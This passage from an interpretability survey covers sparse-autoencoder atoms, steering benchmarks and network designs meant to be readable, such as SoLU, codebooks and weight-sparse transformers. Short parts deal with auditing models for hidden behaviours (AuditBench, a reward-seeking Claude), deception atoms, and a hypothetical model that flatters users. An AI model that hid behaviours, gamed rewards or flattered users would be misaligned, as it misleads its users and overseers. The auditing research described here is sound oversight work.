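Few atoms had both a high input score and a strong effect on the listed tokens. In the first half of the network, atoms mostly had high input scores and almost no effect on those tokens, while in the last third the reverse was true. One early atom was active on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately did not introduce that concept, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a later atom for hair made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

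Keeping only atoms with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score on the larger model to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA's published scores were 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting's were both above 1.07. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for atoms, but Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 when they repeated the test without selecting atoms by output score. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench's reported score therefore did not come from this selection.

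The comparison also favours atoms because selection drops the concepts whose atoms fail the test, while the published baselines cover all the concepts. The higher average therefore doesn't help a user who needs one of the dropped concepts. In a separate sample across all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the atoms.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the atoms' labels. They matched atoms with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also tuned the steering strength for each atom. On several sites, atoms then scored about as well as the published LoRA baseline but below prompting. Prompting also did better on these concepts than on AxBench's, so some of the gain probably came from easier concepts. But the gap between atoms and prompting almost closed on the rating for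 including the concept, which suggests the new labels described what the atoms do.

This method needs thousands of tagged posts, and anyone with those could also compute a difference in means. It is mainly useful for checking labels. If strengthening an atom produces the concept in its label, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production.

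The best way to select atoms is still an open question. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting atoms by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering on three models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the atoms most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering, and that atoms close to a probe's direction tend to work about equally well. If several atoms share a concept, editing only the top-ranked one may therefore miss part of it.

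### Finding concepts nobody had labelled

All these tests begin with a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that atoms are more useful for finding concepts that aren't known in advance. For example, someone may want to know what makes people click on a headline. A probe can predict clicks from the text, but it doesn't list the reasons.

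The method fits a dictionary to numerical summaries of the headlines, selects the atoms that predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. When applied to data on which chatbot responses people prefer, the method showed that people often favoured toxic responses and disliked ones that emphasized environmental sustainability.

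An imperfect atom does less harm when researchers use it to find hypotheses than when they use it as a detector. Once an atom has led them to suspect that surprise makes people click on headlines, they can label headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the atom. If the atom missed half of the surprising headlines, the new labels will include them. The test needs fresh data, though, because with 4,096 atoms and a 5% significance threshold, about 205 would appear to predict clicks by chance even if none did.

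Marks sees more value in using atoms to remove a known but unwanted clue when no labelled data separate it from the intended one. In one experiment, researchers identified and removed the gender-related atoms from a classifier of short biographies that relied on gender, without using examples that isolated gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

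Atoms are better suited to audits, where the unwanted behaviour is usually unknown. *AuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents that search for hidden behaviours in language models. One version gives the agent atoms from a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. A tool records the 50 strongest atoms at each token of 50 fixed prompts, and a second language model filters out those that seem merely grammatical or don't form a coherent group. The filter makes the list manageable but may discard a relevant atom, and the list may not reveal a behaviour that none of the prompts triggers.

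*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a fixed set of atoms learned from a panel of models. An auditor describes each new model in terms of these atoms and separately reports whatever the atoms don't cover. Auditors can then reuse the same atoms in many audits and use interventions to test whether the atoms contribute to a suspicious difference between models.

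So far, this work makes atoms more practical for audits but does not show that they reliably expose problems in deployed models. They did not reliably help in the audit of a reward-seeking Claude described earlier. A missing atom is also weak evidence that a model is safe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in synthetic data. An atom for deception does not prove that a model deceives anyone either, because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, a model can know about lies without telling them.

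### Choosing a method

When labelled examples of a concept are available, a linear probe or a difference in means should be the first method used to detect it. An atom is worth adding only if it improves results on validation data. The final test should include unfamiliar inputs, such as other languages or new jailbreaks. Prompting is the first option to try for making a model express a known concept, followed by fine-tuning if prompting is not reliable enough.

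If the concept is unknown, a dictionary can list candidates. Each candidate needs a test that does not rely on the atom, and the whole search should be compared with methods that take fewer resources, such as asking a language model to read the data.

Atoms are particularly useful when an edit must leave other behaviour unchanged. Removing zⱼdⱼ does nothing where zⱼ is zero, so if an atom is active on one token in 1,000, the edit leaves the other 999 activations at that layer unchanged, whereas a steering vector added at every token changes them all. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a case where, with little labelled data, removing atoms worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. They also cite a case where editing atoms was worse than the baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons. A fair comparison should include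 a steering vector that a probe switches on only when needed.

Before relying on an atom, its user should test three things:

- **Necessity.** On inputs where the behaviour occurs, set the atom's weight to zero, keep the error term, and measure how often the behaviour remains.
- **Sufficiency.** On inputs where the behaviour is absent, raise the weight to a level that the atom reaches naturally, and see whether the behaviour appears.
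- **Specificity.** Check that the atom is active only when the concept is present, and that editing it does not change unrelated behaviour.

Each test needs a control, such as editing other atoms that activate about as strongly and as often. Suppose a model flatters users in 60% of test conversations. If removing an atom lowers this to 20% and removing control atoms lowers it to 55%, about 35 points of the drop are specific to that atom. But if accuracy on unrelated questions also falls from 80% to 60%, the edit may have reduced flattery by damaging the model generally.

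A concept may still matter to a behaviour even if its atom fails the necessity test. As in the example with d₁ and d₂, an overlapping atom may still supply the reading that a later layer uses, or the concept may lie partly in other atoms or in the remainder. Removing a group of related atoms can help distinguish these cases. A comparison between an atom and a steering vector is fair only if the user first adjusts both to change the target behaviour equally, because a weaker edit will usually have fewer side effects.

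## Training networks whose parts can be read

A dictionary fitted to a trained network can miss what the network uses, because training did not require its activations to be sums of a few atoms. Researchers can instead build readability into the network. Unrolled networks do this by making each layer a step of a sparse coding algorithm. Symmetry and Lipschitz constraints restrict what a network computes but do not make its parts easier to name. The methods below keep the depth of an ordinary network and change its activations or weights so that people can read more of them, though each may still leave an unreadable path through the network.

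### Softmax linear units

An early attempt made neurons compete with one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLPs with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax gives each neuron a share proportional to the exponential of its input, and the shares add up to 1. Neurons with large inputs therefore suppress the rest. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which is almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). A feature keeps most of its strength if it has a neuron to itself and loses most of it if it shares several.

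On its own, this change made transformers perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that shifts a layer's activations to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread. The models then performed like ordinary transformers 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

But the normalization also restored the mixtures. In the four-neuron example, SoLU makes the shared pattern about a seventh as long as the concentrated one. LayerNorm then turns the two patterns into (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), which both have length 2. Later layers therefore receive the shared pattern at full strength, while someone inspecting the neurons before normalization sees only weak activity. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron for the words "left" and "right". Far more of its weak activations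 were unrelated to either word after normalization than before, though the person who sorted the examples knew which set each came from.

Members of the team examined each neuron for a minute or two without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the readable share from about 35% to about 60%. In a model with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary version. The difference is about five neurons in a sample of 60, which could be chance.

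Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can be easy to interpret when strongly active and still mix features when weakly active. SoLU pushes mixtures into those weak activations, so the measure probably overstates the gain.

### Codebook features

Weak activations disappear altogether if a layer can output only vectors from a fixed list. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave a network such lists, called codebooks. Each codebook compares an activation a with all its vectors and replaces a with the sum of the k vectors that have the highest cosine similarity to it. With k = 3, the output might be

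c₁₇ + c₄₀₂ + c₉₅₅

Each of these vectors is either present or absent, whereas a dictionary would give each its own weight. This makes a code easier to read, because there is no strength to interpret, but it also discards information. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a and 2a produce the same output, and the network needs separate vectors for "slightly angry" and "furious" if the difference matters. With 10,000 vectors and k = 8, a codebook has about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible outputs, or 91 bits, which is less than three 32-bit numbers contain.

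Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into trained networks and continued training with the original prediction loss plus a term that keeps the chosen vectors close to the activations they replace. The first network predicted sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each written as two digits. Its MLP layers had only 128 neurons each, yet their codebooks learned vectors for individual states and for combinations of a state and a digit that follows it. There are 686 such combinations. The state vectors detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. Swapping in another state's vectors across the MLP layers made the network predict as if the machine were in that state.

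With one vector per codebook, only 63.7% of the transitions this version generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original network. Raising k to 128 and doubling the codebook size increased validity to 95.8%, but a reader then has 128 vectors to interpret at each position.

Adding codebooks also raised the loss substantially on ordinary text. A language model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. With codebooks on its attention heads and k = 8, the loss was 2.74, about the same as the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues could still find vectors for topics in the codebook model and switch them on to make it write about those topics.

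These codebooks restrict only the attention heads, so the MLPs can still add any vector to the residual stream. Putting codebooks with k = 100 on the MLPs instead raised the loss to 3.03. A network with codebooks in both places, like the one for the artificial machine, adds only vectors from those codebooks to its residual stream. The codes then show what each step adds, but ordinary dense weights still determine which codes come next.

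### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the models' weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The next step still computes a gradient for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if one update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights started at 100% and fell to its target over the first half of training. The models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

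The one remaining dense part is a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers that adds a score to each possible next token, based only on the current token. The table bypasses the sparse weights, but it is easy to read because each number concerns one pair of tokens. With the table, the sparse weights do not have to memorize common pairs.

#### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it:

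1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream.
2. When a switch is off, freeze the node at its average activation over the training data, so that it carries no information about the current input.
3. Train the switches to minimize the task's loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on.
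4. Choose the number of nodes at which the loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same training loss. Freezing the circuits' few nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, which showed that the circuits were also necessary. Freezing the other nodes at their average values is a fairly lenient test of whether they matter. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to pass a stricter test, which gives those nodes values from randomly chosen inputs.

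The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections in total, so a reader could plausibly have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

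Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same two brackets occur in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting how a model handles unfamiliar inputs is much stronger evidence of understanding a circuit than giving it a plausible label.

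These are favourable examples, since Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of research on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components they left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts still overlap across several nodes.

#### Describing single weights

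A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions of weights that hold across a model's whole range of text. They set one MLP weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to pick out such tokens.

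A program passed if restoring the weight only where the program applied repaired at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. The program also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions such as "any text". The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose programs passed. The last column gives the share with a reliably good average over ten further samples of text.

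| Model | Original text (%) | New text (%) | Ten further samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model of short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times as many weights with a reliable description. Some of that gap may come from the measurement, because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss very little, so random variation can hide a correct description. The sample from Pythia included no weights with a large effect. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights lacked a reliable description, although about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had one.

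#### The cost of zeros

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, because the same number of connections can then be arranged in more ways.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered nonzero weights cannot use the faster circuits. Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not close the gap, because routing each weight individually takes up space on the chip. The gradient also covers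 the zeroed weights during training, so a model with 20 million nonzero weights, at one in 1,000, has 20 billion weights to update.

Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Better software might reduce the computation required but would not solve this problem. They expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even if the method continued to work.

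A less drastic option restricts only attention and leaves the MLPs dense. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a trained language model until each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original. This leaves fewer components between one atom and the next in diagrams made with cross-layer transcoders.

#### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

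To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention step and MLP. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose code is the sparse model's residual stream. They also trained the two models to work when joined, with one computing the early layers and the other computing the rest.

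They gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark and translated the change through a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and cover only two tasks. Reconstruction error is also a problem again here, because the sparse circuit describes the dense model only as accurately as the bridges translate between the two models.

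### Fine-tuning around a fixed dictionary

Researchers can also adapt an ordinary model to a dictionary. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a trained sparse autoencoder into a language model and slightly adjusted the model's weights with LoRA. This removed between 30% and 55% of the extra loss caused by the autoencoder's reconstructions. For example, if the reconstructions had raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, the adapted model's loss would be between 2.09 and 2.14. The adjustments were still improving after 15 million tokens, so more training might help.

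In these experiments, Chen and colleagues changed only the layers after the autoencoder. A given text therefore produces the same codes as before, so labels based on where the atoms are active remain valid. Labels based on an atom's effect need new tests, because the later layers may now use that atom differently.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) took an autoencoder with 65,536 atoms, 20 of them active per token, and trained it further with a penalty on the squared overlaps between atoms, much like the one Sigg and colleagues used. They then froze the atoms, placed the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the encoder on mathematical word problems.

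The penalty should make edits more precise by reducing the overlap between atoms, since strengthening one atom also changes the readings along any that overlap with it. Miller and colleagues inserted atoms at a strength of 200, so an overlap of 0.05 adds a false reading of 10. The penalty cannot remove every overlap, because for this many atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound gives a coherence (the largest overlap between any two atoms) of at least 0.02.

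They tested the edits by replacing the atom for one first name with the atom for another while the model solved a problem. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, and the share of correct solutions stayed about the same. The other measures were less consistent. Compared with no penalty, the edited answers were slightly closer to the originals with the strongest penalty but further from them with the two weaker ones. The name also doesn't affect the arithmetic, so the test does not show that someone could edit one step of the reasoning this cleanly.

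Miller and colleagues compared their models with an otherwise identical one that had no penalty. Their results therefore show that making the atoms near-orthogonal reduced accuracy little, but not how much the dictionary itself reduced it.

This design leaves no path around the dictionary at layer 13. The model discards the reconstruction error, so everything it passes on about a token has to fit into the code. This does not guarantee that the code is readable. When a small language model had to match an atom's description to the right passage out of five, it succeeded in 37% to 47% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The layers before and after the dictionary are also ordinary ones, so a reader can see what passes through the dictionary but not how the model computed it or what it does next.

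### CRATE and the path around its code

CRATE-α, the stronger version of the transformer with a sparse coding step in every layer, has a shortcut around each block and its dictionary. Anything the block's sparse code leaves out can still reach the next layer through this shortcut, so the code is an incomplete account of what the layer passes on. The shortcut improved accuracy only modestly.

Knowing the formula for every layer does not tell us what each atom means. CRATE's designers can say which objective each step was meant to improve, but people have not tested its atoms the way they tested SoLU's neurons. It is therefore hard to compare how much readability CRATE gains with how much accuracy it loses.

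### Readable features for galaxy images

In some applications, the readable features are the main goal. The astronomer John Wu wanted to learn which visible properties of galaxies are related to their chemistry. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, used an ordinary 18-layer ResNet that ends in 512 features. He added one operation, which keeps the four strongest features for each image and sets the rest to zero. The prediction is a weighted sum of those four, so it has the form

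prediction = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

One network predicted metallicity, the abundance of oxygen relative to hydrogen in a galaxy's gas. Astronomers measure it on a logarithmic scale, in units called dex. Metallicity varied by 0.207 dex across the 117,223 galaxies. The two most common features predicted it with an error of 0.087 dex, or about 22%, and four features reduced the error to 0.086 dex. An ordinary convolutional network in earlier work had an error of 0.085 dex, so sparsity barely reduced accuracy.

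Training with the constraint mattered. When Wu instead trained an ordinary network and then reduced its final features to two principal components, the error was 0.175 dex. The features contained the information, but no two of the leading directions held enough of it.

The first feature responds most strongly to red galaxies with bright centres and raises the predicted metallicity. The second responds to blue discs seen edge-on and lowers it. A galaxy's chemistry does not depend on the viewing angle, so the second feature looks like a mistake. Wu traces it to a known bias in the data, which arises because the telescope's optical fibres collect light from the metal-poor outskirts of an edge-on disc but miss them when the disc faces the Earth. The readable feature revealed a flaw in the measurements that an accuracy score would not have shown.

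The labels are less precise than they sound. The first feature is active in 99.6% of the galaxies, so it works more like a scale than a detector for one type of galaxy, and its label describes only the galaxies at the top of that scale. The equation gives each feature's exact contribution to a prediction, but the convolutional layers below the features are the same as in any ResNet, so it is as hard as before to trace how the network gets from pixels to "blue and edge-on".

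### How large these models are

The largest model in these experiments is still the SoLU transformer of 2022, with about 50 billion parameters. Readability also improved least in that model, and its LayerNorms still allow hidden features to pass through. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to about two billion parameters, with a dictionary at a single layer. Codebooks have been used in models of up to 410 million parameters. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still put the limit for sparse-weight models at tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

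Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse training to produce a frontier model. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look for the same circuits in larger dense models. They also propose training a sparse model, with bridges to a frontier model, on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would take far less computation but would explain the frontier model only on inputs of that kind.
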